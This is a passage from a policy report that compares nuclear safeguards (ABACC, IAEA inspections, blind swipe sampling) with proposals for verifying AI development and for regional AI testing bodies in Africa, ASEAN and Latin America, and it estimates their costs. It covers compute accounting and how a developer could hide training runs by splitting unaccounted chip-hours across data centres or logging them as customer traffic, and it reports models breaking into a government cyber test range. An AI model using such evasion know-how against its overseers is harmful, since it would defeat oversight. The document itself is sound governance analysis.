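ABACC is a poor model for aiding weak states because both its members were already capable in this field. Both can enrich uranium, and each had experts who could understand the other's work, so they needed assurance more than expertise. A group of states with no evaluators could rotate inspectors for years without learning how to test a frontier model.

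No other countries have copied ABACC. Two of its directors told Dunlap in 2014 that it had depended on compatible technical systems, political and military trust, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. One thought that parts of the system might work in the Middle East, while the other doubted that any other region would adopt it. They also pointed out that far more countries have joined nuclear-weapon-free zones than have accepted a neighbour's inspectors. Dunlap counts 114 countries in the zones, while ABACC has two members. This comparison somewhat overstates countries' reluctance to accept a neighbour's inspectors, since many of the 114 have little to inspect.

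### Two agencies in one plant

The IAEA inspects the same facilities under an agreement with Brazil, Argentina and ABACC. The four parties signed it in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. The agreement (IAEA, 1991) makes the common system the basis for the IAEA's work. The IAEA must take account of how well that system works, and both agencies must avoid unnecessary duplication, but the IAEA must also make its own measurements and observations.

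The agencies inspect together and share equipment, but each reaches its own conclusion. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. The agencies audit accounting records with common software, and in 2024 they held 28 technical meetings, some with the national authorities present.

ABACC's secretary, Marco Marzo, thinks the IAEA still repeats too much of the work of regional inspectorates. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, reports that the IAEA had about 300 inspectors in 2023, who spent more than 14,000 days in the field, and a regular safeguards budget of around €150 million. About 37% of its safeguards spending went to countries that already had a regional inspectorate, either ABACC or its European counterpart, Euratom. In 1999 an expert group proposed ways for the IAEA to take regional systems into account in its planning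 and evaluations, and Marzo complains that the agency has ignored the proposals.

Marzo's agency would gain influence if the IAEA relied on it more. The 37% also doesn't measure waste, because these countries have many nuclear facilities and would be expensive to inspect anyway. If the IAEA simply accepted ABACC's findings, everyone else would have to trust two neighbours to report honestly on each other.

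A random audit would be a sensible compromise. ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments in 2024. If 5% of them were wrong, rechecking 60 at random would give the IAEA about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). An AI centre could check its members' scoring in the same way instead of repeating all of it. However, the audit would probably miss a single deliberate error, because if only one of the 1,581 results were false, a sample of 60 would have less than a 4% chance of including it.

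### A sample with no country on the label

Inspectors also collect dust by wiping surfaces in a plant with cotton cloths. Particles in the dust can reveal work with uranium or plutonium that the state did not declare. Inspectors take several swipes from the same spot so that more than one laboratory can examine the material.

The IAEA gives each swipe sample a label that hides the country and the place it came from. It screens the samples for radioactivity and for the main elements present, then sends them to laboratories in member states. It also mixes in control samples whose composition it knows, without telling the laboratories which they are, so that wrong results on the controls reveal problems with a laboratory's methods.

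The wider network, which also analyses samples of nuclear material, has 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The countries include China, Russia, the United States and Brazil. The IAEA also has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, so it doesn't depend entirely on national ones. It runs regular comparisons between laboratories, much like those between metrology institutes.

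A laboratory that doesn't know which country a dust sample came from can't easily help a friendly government or harm a hostile one, and it learns less about a rival's plant. If laboratories in two countries get the same result from samples taken at the same place, the inspected state will find it harder to dismiss the finding as one government's invention.

None of the 13 countries is poor. A low-resource state benefits from the network without running a qualified laboratory, but it has to trust the IAEA to choose the laboratories and interpret their results.

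### States with almost nothing to inspect

Most states have little or no nuclear material, so full safeguards would burden them needlessly. The IAEA therefore offers a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual obligations.

The original version suspended a state's duty to send the IAEA a first report on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's right to carry out verification in the country. The agency therefore had to rely on a state's own statement that it had almost no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, its board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter text.

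States have been slow to adopt the new text. By the end of June 2025, 86 states had it and 13 still had the original. The IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions about states with the original text because it doesn't have enough information. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) shows that this was still a problem in June 2026, more than twenty years after the board's decision.

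A shortage of officials probably explains the delay more than secrecy does. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, explains that a government needs approval from several bodies that may not otherwise work together (VCDNP, 2022). Progress often depends on a "safeguards champion", a person or small group who understands why the change matters and does most of the work. Fiji, which has no specialised trade lawyers either, updated its protocol in 2024.

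The IAEA gives such governments a good deal of help. In the year to June 2025 it trained more than 350 people from 147 states. COMPASS, its most intensive programme, was working with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, with support from 18 partners. The programme's twenty activities that year included two reviews of national regulations, two training courses and a mock inspection. Advisers may visit a country to find out what it lacks before they design the help, as they did in Bolivia and Cameroon. Regional bodies such as the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network and the African Commission on Nuclear Energy also hold workshops.

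The IAEA also runs a nine-month traineeship, the same length as the ACWL's. The eight trainees in 2024 included people from Namibia, Rwanda and Togo. Since 1983, 191 people from 75 states have taken part, or between four and five a year. These figures don't show how many countries now keep better records. COMPASS at least starts with a particular country's problems, which a general course can't do.

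The protocols are a warning to an AI centre about relaxing obligations for small members. The centre could reasonably let Malawi pay less or run no tests, but excusing it from reporting AI incidents would be a mistake, because the centre would then know least about the places where the products have been tested least. A short yearly return would be enough, provided governments had to send one even when they had nothing to report. Otherwise the centre couldn't tell a country without incidents from one where nobody was looking for them.

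The same goes for developers. A rule that exempts companies below a certain size or computing budget may be sensible, but not if a company's own statement is the only evidence that it qualifies.

### Who agrees to be inspected

Argentina lets Brazilian inspectors in because it agreed to by treaty and because its own inspectors can go to Brazil. A shared AI centre owned by low-resource states would have neither basis for access. Its members would want to inspect companies in the United States and China, which would have made no commitment to admit them and would have no reason to want inspections of the member states in return.

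Even the IAEA's inspections depend on states' consent, and the most powerful states have consented to the least. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states don't have to, but they have signed "voluntary offer" agreements that open some of their civilian facilities to inspection. An AI regime that copied this arrangement might exempt the countries where frontier developers are based.

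A state can also stop cooperating after it has consented to inspections. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported to its board that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. The European Union said the agency couldn't verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared earlier because Iran wasn't cooperating, and insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement. The IAEA could usefully report what it didn't know, but it couldn't enter plants without Iran's consent.

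The nearest equivalent of ABACC in AI would be an agreement between the United States and China under which each sends experts to check the other's developers. Both countries have secrets to protect, reason to fear each other, and the expertise to carry out the checks. Low-resource states would not be parties to the agreement, but they might still benefit from it, particularly if a separate body could make its own checks and publish its conclusions, as the IAEA does in Brazil and Argentina.

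Low-resource states could, however, let each other inspect the parts of AI systems that they control. If Kenya and Tanzania both used chatbots in public services, a Kenyan team could examine how a Tanzanian ministry had set up its chatbot, what filters it used, which logs it kept and how it had handled complaints, and a Tanzanian team could do the same in Kenya. Much of this would not require the developer's permission. These inspections wouldn't resolve questions about the underlying model, but they would give both governments a reason to keep proper records.

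### What an AI centre could borrow

Joint inspection is probably the most useful nuclear safeguards practice to copy. A centre might persuade a developer to let one of the centre's staff join a team from an AI institute that already has access. The visitor would see the same evidence as the team and write a separate verdict. This would be much less trouble for the developer than a second full inspection, and the centre would need one or two specialists instead of ten. The developer, the host government, the institute and the centre could sign an agreement that lets the centre make some measurements of its own, because otherwise the visitor would be little more than an observer.

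ABACC's use of industry staff is harder to transfer to AI. An engineer from OpenAI would understand Anthropic's training records better than almost any civil servant, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to share those records with a competitor.

Blind distribution would work well for scoring answers. A coordinator could remove the developers' names from several chatbots' answers and send each answer to readers in two countries. It could also plant answers that experts had already judged. Suppose a laboratory receives 40 planted answers that are clearly harmful and flags only 30. It seems to catch about 75% of harmful answers, so if it reports a 6% failure rate for a chatbot, the true rate is probably nearer 8% (0.06 / 0.75), assuming it raises no false alarms. With only 40 planted answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 10%.

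The source of a chatbot's answers would be harder to hide than the source of a dust sample. Chatbots have recognisable styles, especially when they refuse a request, so an experienced reader might guess which company made one. The coordinator could delete names but could not rewrite the answers without changing what the readers were judging. Even so, readers are less likely to favour a company if they can only guess which answers came from its chatbot.

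The four-party agreement bars the IAEA from passing on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except that it may give specific information to its board and to staff who need it for their work, and only as far as its duties require. A similar rule would reassure developers. But the agreement also lets the IAEA publish summaries of information on nuclear material only if the states concerned consent. A centre that accepted the same condition from a developer could not publish without that developer's consent. It could instead agree to protect specified secrets while keeping the right to publish its conclusions and to state what it had not been allowed to see.

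It also makes sense for one inspectorate to serve many states, perhaps even more in AI than in nuclear energy. The IAEA has to cover almost every country, while an AI inspectorate could begin with the handful of companies that train frontier systems.

### Nothing is missing when somebody copies a model

Governments have agreed on what to list in a nuclear declaration and in which units, so two inspectors can check the same entry. AI developers' safety reports have no agreed format. One company may describe its internal models in detail and another may leave them out, without either necessarily breaking a rule. Before anyone could inspect developers as the IAEA inspects states, governments would have to agree on what developers should declare. The list might include each large model a company has trained, who can access its weights, which versions its staff use internally, and every serious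 incident.

The harder problem is that nuclear safeguards count physical material, while a model's weights can be copied. Stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the plant with a kilogram less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector who checked it would find nothing missing. Dangerous abilities can't be added up like kilograms either. A model may become better at hacking because somebody has given it a new tool, even though its weights haven't changed.

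For this reason, many proposals for AI safeguards count computing power instead. Chips are physical, and training a frontier model takes a great many. One could draw up a balance much like the one for uranium. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips in a data centre for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million chip-hours. It declares 13 million for training registered models, 6.5 million for serving customers and 1.5 million for idle time and repairs. That leaves 0.6 million chip-hours unaccounted for.

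Whether this matters depends on what the developer could have done with them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing hours amount to

600,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations.

This is less than a tenth of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the developer could not have secretly trained a model that reached the threshold at this data centre in those 90 days. It could have done so by hiding the same amount of computation in each of twelve data centres. Inspectors would therefore need to add up the gaps across all the company's data centres.

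The bookkeeping also depends on developers honestly labelling what their chips are used for. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal by Shavit for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's secrets stay safe. If 100 of the 10,000 chips were running a secret job, challenging 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of reaching at least one. But chips serving customers are busy too, so the auditor would still have to compare the results with the developer's usage reports, and a dishonest developer could record secret training as customer traffic.

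Random checks also work only on chips that are on the list. Gomes reports that American authorities broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If one buyer had put them all in one place, they could have performed 10²⁵ operations in under two months at the same assumed speed. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with undeclared plants, which is one reason they collect dust samples and buy satellite images. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, but 5,300 chips would fit in a fairly ordinary one.

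### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

Belfield's plan borrows the most from the nuclear system. National regulators would require developers to report large training runs, protect their models and open their data centres to audits. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that each country's regulator enforced them. Like the IAEA, it would both verify compliance and help countries share in research and its benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would bar countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

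The plan depends on only a few companies being involved. Belfield counts only one to three suppliers at many steps in AI chip production, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control. An agency could concentrate on the five to ten largest AI companies. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of computing power, for instance because they found better algorithms or could spread training across many sites.

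The most serious objection is that the United States and China might refuse to join. Belfield answers that access to chips would give countries a reason to take part. This could persuade a country that imports chips, but it is a much weaker incentive for the country that controls their export. Inspectors could end up checking the few data centres in low-resource states while the largest developers answered only to their own governments. Anyone setting up a shared centre would have to ask from the start whether the rules applied equally to the host states.

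Gomes starts from the other side of this divide, arguing that poorer countries need open-weight models and that restricting them would push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. He too wants an international body like the IAEA, but one that makes open models safer to use. Special hardware would record training runs and limit how much work a chip could do without such a record, so a country could keep the model and still accept some oversight. Gomes acknowledges problems with older chips, running the system at scale, and civil liberties. A government that could see every large computation in the country might well use that power against journalists or opponents.

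Another objection is that computing power is a poor guide to danger. Removing a model's safeguards can take so little training that inspectors counting chip-hours would never detect it. One can reply that inspections would target new frontier models, and that somebody has to train a dangerous model before anybody else can modify it. This reasonably supports counting chips as one safeguard among several. But counting chips would do little to help a health ministry find out whether a chatbot gives harmful advice in Hausa, since that doesn't depend on how many chips trained it.

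Belfield expects this to take years or decades. He suggests beginning with evaluations by AI institutes, then strengthening their network, agreeing on safeguards at international summits, monitoring compliance and finally trying out inspections of data centres. By late 2026 governments had started on the first two steps. The proposed chip agreement could give poorer states some influence over the remaining steps, because it would need their signatures. In return for opening their own data centres to inspection, they could ask for seats on the agency's board, places for their staff on its inspection teams, and the right to read its findings about the largest developers.

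## Proposals for regional AI testing bodies

Southeast Asian and African governments have begun to set up regional AI bodies, and researchers have proposed more. So far none seems to have tested a frontier AI system for its members. Some are meant only to give advice or do research, and others barely operate.

### Southeast Asia's AI safety network

ASEAN, an association of eleven Southeast Asian states, has the most developed plan. In October 2025, its leaders adopted a declaration to create an AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE, which would share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. Participation is voluntary, and ministers still had to work out how to run and fund the network, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. CADE's list of the network's functions does not include testing models.

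The ASEAN AI Safety Network's start date has slipped. Malaysia's digital minister promised a headquarters in Kuala Lumpur for early 2026 (The Star, *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL*, 2025). In July 2026, ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising that the network would be formally established "within this year" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

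The case for pooling testing capacity is strong in ASEAN. Many member states lack the expertise to audit proprietary algorithms, according to ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025). Members also differ widely in how ready their governments are for AI. A ranking cited in CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* puts Singapore 2nd in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand already have national bodies that work on AI safety or governance, which a regional network could build on.

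The region also has a shared high-performance computing facility, the first open to all ASEAN members, which ASEAN (2026) welcomed in May. It is a general research facility with 4.2 petaflops of GPU power (4.2 million billion operations a second) and no announced link to AI SAFE. Its usefulness for testing depends on how ASEAN counted the petaflops. Supercomputer operators usually count high-precision arithmetic, while AI companies count a faster, less precise kind. The figure would equal about sixty Nvidia H100 chips by the first method and about four by the second. A trillion-parameter open-weight model needs at least thirteen, so the facility could hold one only if ASEAN used the first method.

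### Africa's council and two proposals for testing

Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries, formally set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025. The council's job is to make strategic recommendations (The Herald's *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council*) on computing, data, skills, uses of AI and policy (CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*). Seven of its fifteen members are government ministers, and the rest come from outside government, including people from Microsoft, Google and the Gates Foundation (Biometric Update's *Major AI DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled*).

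*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), a brief for the American think tank Brookings, explains how the council could add testing. It proposes that the council first convene a temporary working group of African experts to advise it and speak for the region at international meetings. A permanent task force would follow, to make sure that AI models used in Africa met safety standards. It could build on existing centres, such as the ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute. As countries set up their own units, the task force would gradually become a forum where they compared methods.

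The main argument for this plan is that a regional group could, in the view of Wiaterek and colleagues, act sooner than the one to two years or more that other recommendations allow for building national AI governance. But the council has been slow to take up the idea. It first met in person in March 2026, ten months after the brief appeared. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, mentions policy coordination, training and partnerships, but no working group or testing.

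In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) instead proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that Africa's 54 countries can't each build a sophisticated testing institute, and that civil society groups should help run a shared one because they often hear about harm before officials do. The African Union has more member states than Smart Africa and already has a continental AI strategy. But that strategy is non-binding guidance (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*), so it would not oblige a government to join an institute or act on its findings. The two proposals would also compete for the same few specialists.

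### A research network and a development bank

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began work at a summit in India in February 2026. Its founders are research and civil society organisations, including Digital Futures Lab, ITS Rio in Brazil, and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. They announced five projects for the first year: multilingual benchmarks, a taxonomy of gender-related harms, guidelines for public procurement, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI tools for health workers. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) also reports that Microsoft committed to invest in infrastructure.

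At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests might catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that took this literally could miss a medical emergency.

A government could use the research network's benchmarks or hire one of its members, but a ministry needs a testing service that will accept its request, sign a confidentiality agreement, meet a deadline and repeat the test when the developer updates the model. None of the regional bodies has yet shown that it can do this. The network may still produce usable tests before the intergovernmental bodies do, because its members already do research and don't need ministers to agree on a mandate.

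In Latin America, a regional testing service could build on fAIr LAC, an Inter-American Development Bank initiative on the responsible use of AI. In 2021, fAIr LAC sponsored an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse, and published the results. The initiative is not itself a proposal for a shared laboratory.

| | Africa AI Council | African Union institute | Global South Network | ASEAN AI SAFE | fAIr LAC |
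|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Exists; testing task force only proposed | Proposed | Exists | Declared; formal launch promised for 2026 | Exists |
| Members | Seven ministers, eight others | African Union states | Research and civil society groups on three continents | ASEAN's eleven states | Undocumented |
| Mandate | Recommendations on AI policy and development | Evidence on AI safety in African settings | Evaluation, research and advocacy | Voluntary cooperation, training and research | Responsible use of AI |
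| Staff | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Budget | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Computing power | Undocumented | Undocumented | Amount undocumented; Microsoft has promised investment | Undocumented; ASEAN has a separate shared computer | Undocumented |
| Access to models | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Hospital records with one system's predictions, for one audit |
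| Output so far | First meeting in person | None | Five projects announced | Declaration; choice of Kuala Lumpur | Published audit of Robot Laura |

The empty rows in the table matter more than the differences between the columns, because a government deciding whether to join any of these bodies could not find out how many tests it might get or whether the body would have staff able to run them.

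### Frontier models or systems already in use?

Not everybody agrees that such a body should test frontier models at all. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that the greater gap is in checking the systems that already help decide who gets welfare, medical care or credit. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of such systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard believe AI institutes won't close this gap because the institutes' mandates concern the capabilities of frontier models.

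Galdon Clavell and Magaard work with Eticas, an auditing organisation, and their best evidence is an Eticas audit that its commissioners never released. The audit covered a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk, which drew on records of 3.9 million children. The model's developers reported a score of 0.94, which means that, given one child who was later separated from their family and one who wasn't, the model assigns the first child the higher risk 94% of the time. Caseworkers could easily misread this as meaning that the model is right 94% of the time.

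The practical results look much worse. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated from their families, and the system raised an alert for the 5% with the highest scores. If it did this for all 3.9 million children, it would flag 195,000, while around 11,700 would be separated. At the 73% detection rate that the auditors measured, it would find about 8,500 of those 11,700 and miss 3,200, so only one flagged child in 23 would be separated. Some of the other flagged children may well need help too. But the developers had chosen separation as the target because it was the easiest outcome to predict, and many children suffer serious abuse without the state ever removing them from home. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers had left out of its training data.

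No test of a frontier model would have revealed any of this. The child-welfare model was a statistical tool built from one government's records, and its faults came from choices about data and targets. The audit of Robot Laura found a similar problem. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were correct for 68% of the men it flagged but only 39% of the women, and it also missed a larger share of women in danger than of men in danger.

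Galdon Clavell and Magaard would benefit from more demand for audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Their count also covers only published work, so the true number of audits is higher; two of Eticas's own audits are missing from the public record. Even if the total were five times larger, most of the known systems would have had no independent check.

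Anton Leicht, who wants states without AI developers to focus on how people use AI, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the United States treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, so international agreements can't bind it. European technology rules once spread abroad partly because few politicians paid attention to them, but many more now pay attention to AI.

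Schwab and colleagues also argue for examining the model itself. Developers establish a model's capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them, but an audit of a single product may not reveal them. For example, whether an image model can produce sexual pictures of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A government that audited only the products its ministries had bought might never look for this ability.

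Some dangers don't require anyone in the country to use the model. If a government banned every chatbot, criminals abroad could still use one to attack its hospitals. Rules about deployment can't prevent this, which is the most serious weakness in Leicht's position. But this danger doesn't by itself justify a low-resource state running its own cyber tests. A state that confirmed a model was good at hacking couldn't retrain the model. It could repair its networks and warn its banks, but it could do both based on a British test result. A regional body needs somebody who can read such results critically, which takes far fewer people than repeating the tests.

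A regional body's own tests would add most in areas that nobody else tests, such as local languages, local frauds and the systems that member governments use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are therefore probably right about where to assign the first staff, even if frontier models pose risks as serious as those from welfare algorithms.

The two kinds of testing also overlap. If ten hospitals in a region run chatbots built on the same model, and the model misinterprets "thrown away water", all ten chatbots probably have the fault. One team could test once how well the model interprets medical phrases, then check only what each hospital had added, such as filters or instructions. A ministry could also use the results to choose a supplier. None of this requires power over the developer, so Leicht's doubts about enforcement are not a reason to avoid testing models.

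### One laboratory, a network or an office that commissions tests

A regional body could take at least three forms. It could be a single laboratory with its own staff and computers, a network whose members divide the work, or a small office that hires others to run tests.

A shared laboratory is best for work that needs expensive equipment or tight security, such as running the largest open-weight models without their safeguards. If each member state bought its own chips, most of those chips would sit idle, and one building is easier to protect than eleven. If a developer ever agreed to share an unreleased model, it would also prefer to deal with one secure site and one legal body that could sign a contract and be held responsible for a leak.

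The same laboratory would be poorly suited to testing in many languages. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, the research network behind the Uhura benchmark, works on about 50 of them, as its language hub's director said at the Indian launch. Employing two readers for each of those 50 would require 100 people, most of whom would have little to do between tests. The problem is smaller in Latin America, where testing in Spanish and Portuguese would cover most users, although a laboratory there would still need outside help with Quechua or Guaraní.

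A network suits language testing much better than a single laboratory, because each team can work where people speak the language. It also makes differences in law easier to handle. Thailand punishes insults to its king, so a chatbot's joke about the monarchy could be illegal there but legal in the Philippines. A single failure rate for both countries would be wrong for at least one of them. Teams in a network could share the chatbot's answers and let each country score them under its own law.

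Audits of systems in use may also have to be done locally, because they can require patient or welfare records that data-protection rules bar from leaving the country. Kenya's team, for instance, could send its method to Uganda and help Ugandan staff apply it to records that stay in Kampala.

The strongest members of a network tend to do most of the work, as Singapore did in the joint tests by AI institutes, so Laos might supply translations for years without learning to run a test. A voluntary network also can't make a member share an embarrassing result. ASEAN may have a partial remedy for this. According to Kao, its members planned to sign a legally binding agreement on the digital economy in November 2026, which covers cooperation on AI. They could later use it to commit themselves to exchanging test reports, which AI SAFE has no power to require.

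A commissioning office would be the quickest to set up. If a ministry asked whether a benefits algorithm treats rural applicants fairly, for example, three or four specialists would turn this into a testable question, decide what data the test needed, hire a university or firm to run it, check the work and explain the result. The same staff could read developers' safety reports for every member state. Ministries that can't run a test usually can't judge one either, so the staff would need enough technical skill to recognise a bad audit.

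Development agencies have shown that commissioning can work. Besides Robot Laura, Eticas assessed thirteen systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026 in partnership with Germany's development agency. The systems included a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. The assessments were lighter than full audits, but each found problems that the developers could act on. The project teams shared code, training data and models, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute partly to the agency's support.

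Auditors without a sponsor of this kind may not get access to the system they want to test. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match records about people, but was denied access and could publish only its method and its findings on human rights. A commissioning office should therefore get a written promise of access from the ministry before hiring anyone.

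Members of a regional office should also agree in advance on how to publish its audits. Eticas delivered its report on the child-welfare model in March 2020, but the report has not been released, so a neighbouring government could have bought a similar system since then without learning about its faults. Members could publish every audit after a fixed period, perhaps six months, with personal data and security details removed.

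The shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle, because an office can't commission work that nobody can do. Galdon Clavell and Magaard believe that steady, funded demand would create the missing firms. This is plausible for systems like Robot Laura, which the auditors examined with interviews, 2,874 hospital records and a standard set of fairness measures. It is much less plausible for tests of whether a frontier model can attack a power grid, because money alone won't quickly produce people with those skills or persuade a developer to give them access.

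Rivalry among members is a bigger problem for some of these forms than for others. Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in 2025, and neither would want the other's staff to read a report on how AI agents had broken into its own ministries. Such a case would be very hard to handle in a joint laboratory, but an office could give it to a contractor outside the region and keep the file closed to other members. A test of a public chatbot in Thai or Khmer reveals no government secrets, so even hostile neighbours could share the results.

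Most low-resource regions could sensibly start with a small office that commissions audits and can call on language teams in several countries, then add a laboratory once members have enough work for it. ASEAN already has several of the parts, including a planned secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, national institutes and a shared computer. Some of its members may want to go further than AI SAFE does. In September, Singapore's foreign minister called for common testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). But AI SAFE would first need a mandate to commission tests, and its members have not yet settled who would pay for them.

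## What a shared centre would cost and who could pay

The budgets of existing AI institutes give some idea of what a new testing body would need. Britain's AI Security Institute is by far the largest. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029–30. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't give a time period. Spread over four years, the extra money would raise the budget to £90 million a year.

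| Institute | Funding | Rough average in US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60 million a year to 2029–30, before the extra £120 million | $78 million |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | $7 million |
| Singapore | S$50 million over five years from 2022, for the whole Digital Trust Centre | $8 million |

(The last column assumes $1.30 to the pound, $0.72 to the Canadian dollar and $0.77 to the Singapore dollar.)

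According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. Its funding comes to no more than £660,000 a year for each technical employee, though it also pays for other staff and research grants.

By contrast, a small office in a government department directs Canada's institute, and most of the research happens elsewhere, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). CIFAR, a research body, awards grants to academics, and the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that Canada promised the institute another C$50 million in June 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the expansion would include "transparent evaluations of AI models".

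Singapore is the most encouraging case for a poorer group of states. The Digital Trust Centre, which houses its AI institute, has had a S$50 million grant since October 2022, which The Edge Singapore reports runs for five years. The grant also covers research on other digital technology. Yet Singapore's institute helped lead all three of the network's joint exercises and ran models in each. It may have other government money too, but a team that doesn't try to do everything Britain does seems able to do a lot with about US$8 million a year.

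### Running a test and building one

Running a test can cost little, even on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all twelve of its attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and the quickest cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). For the older GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429. If every completed attempt had cost the median for its model, the total for both models would have been under $7,000.

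The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Neither organisation's costs are public. If five engineers had worked on the network throughout, at $120,000 a year each, their pay alone would have come to $250,000, enough for nearly 1,500 attempts at the median price.

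Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why this work takes so long. The institute's early cyber tests were puzzles in which a model had to find a piece of text hidden on a server. These are cheap to set up and a computer can score them, but they barely resemble a company's network. A realistic test network needs powerful servers that run many virtual machines, with several operating systems, firewalls between the machines, and defensive software that might detect an intruder. It also needs believable contents, such as a document on one machine that reveals something useful about another. The people who can build this are mostly busy defending real networks.

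A test can also quickly become less useful. In April a model completed the AI Security Institute's earlier network, The Last Ones, for the first time, and the institute then built a series of harder ones. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Two models have now solved it every time, so it can't show which of them is better at getting in, although it can still show which is faster. The hypothetical $250,000 comes to about $83,000 for each of the three models that the institute reported testing on Zero Energy.

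A shared centre might get more use out of such a network, because the open-weight models it could test most easily are months behind the frontier. But it would need Britain's permission to use Zero Energy, and it would have to keep the details secret, since a model that had seen the solution in training would pass too easily.

Even when a test needs little preparation, reading the results can take a lot of staff time. When the AI Security Institute used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, one model found a serious attack for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 in model fees. Having a model read source code was easy to set up, but it took more human time than any other method in the project because it produced so many reports that the most experienced engineers had to pick out the important ones.

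### A budget of $5 million

Suppose twenty low-resource states set up a centre with this annual budget:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 25 staff at $120,000 each | $3.0 million |
| Model use and computing | $1.0 million |
| Native-language scorers | $0.5 million |
| Security and travel | $0.5 million |
| Total | $5.0 million |

The staff budget is probably too low. The $120,000 per person has to cover pensions, insurance and office space as well as pay, and the centre would compete for evaluators with companies in San Francisco. The ACWL, with roughly the same total budget, employs only nine to twelve lawyers. If the average cost per person were $200,000, the total would rise to $7 million. Basing the centre in a cheaper city would reduce costs only for staff willing to live there.

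On the estimates given earlier, eight reviews of safety-report sections would take about two of the centre's 25 staff, and four company-wide audits would take seven. Building two networks like Zero Energy each year would take another four. That leaves twelve for language tests, computer systems, training, legal work, management and answering ministries' questions. If developers refused access for the audits, those seven people could work on language tests or incidents instead.

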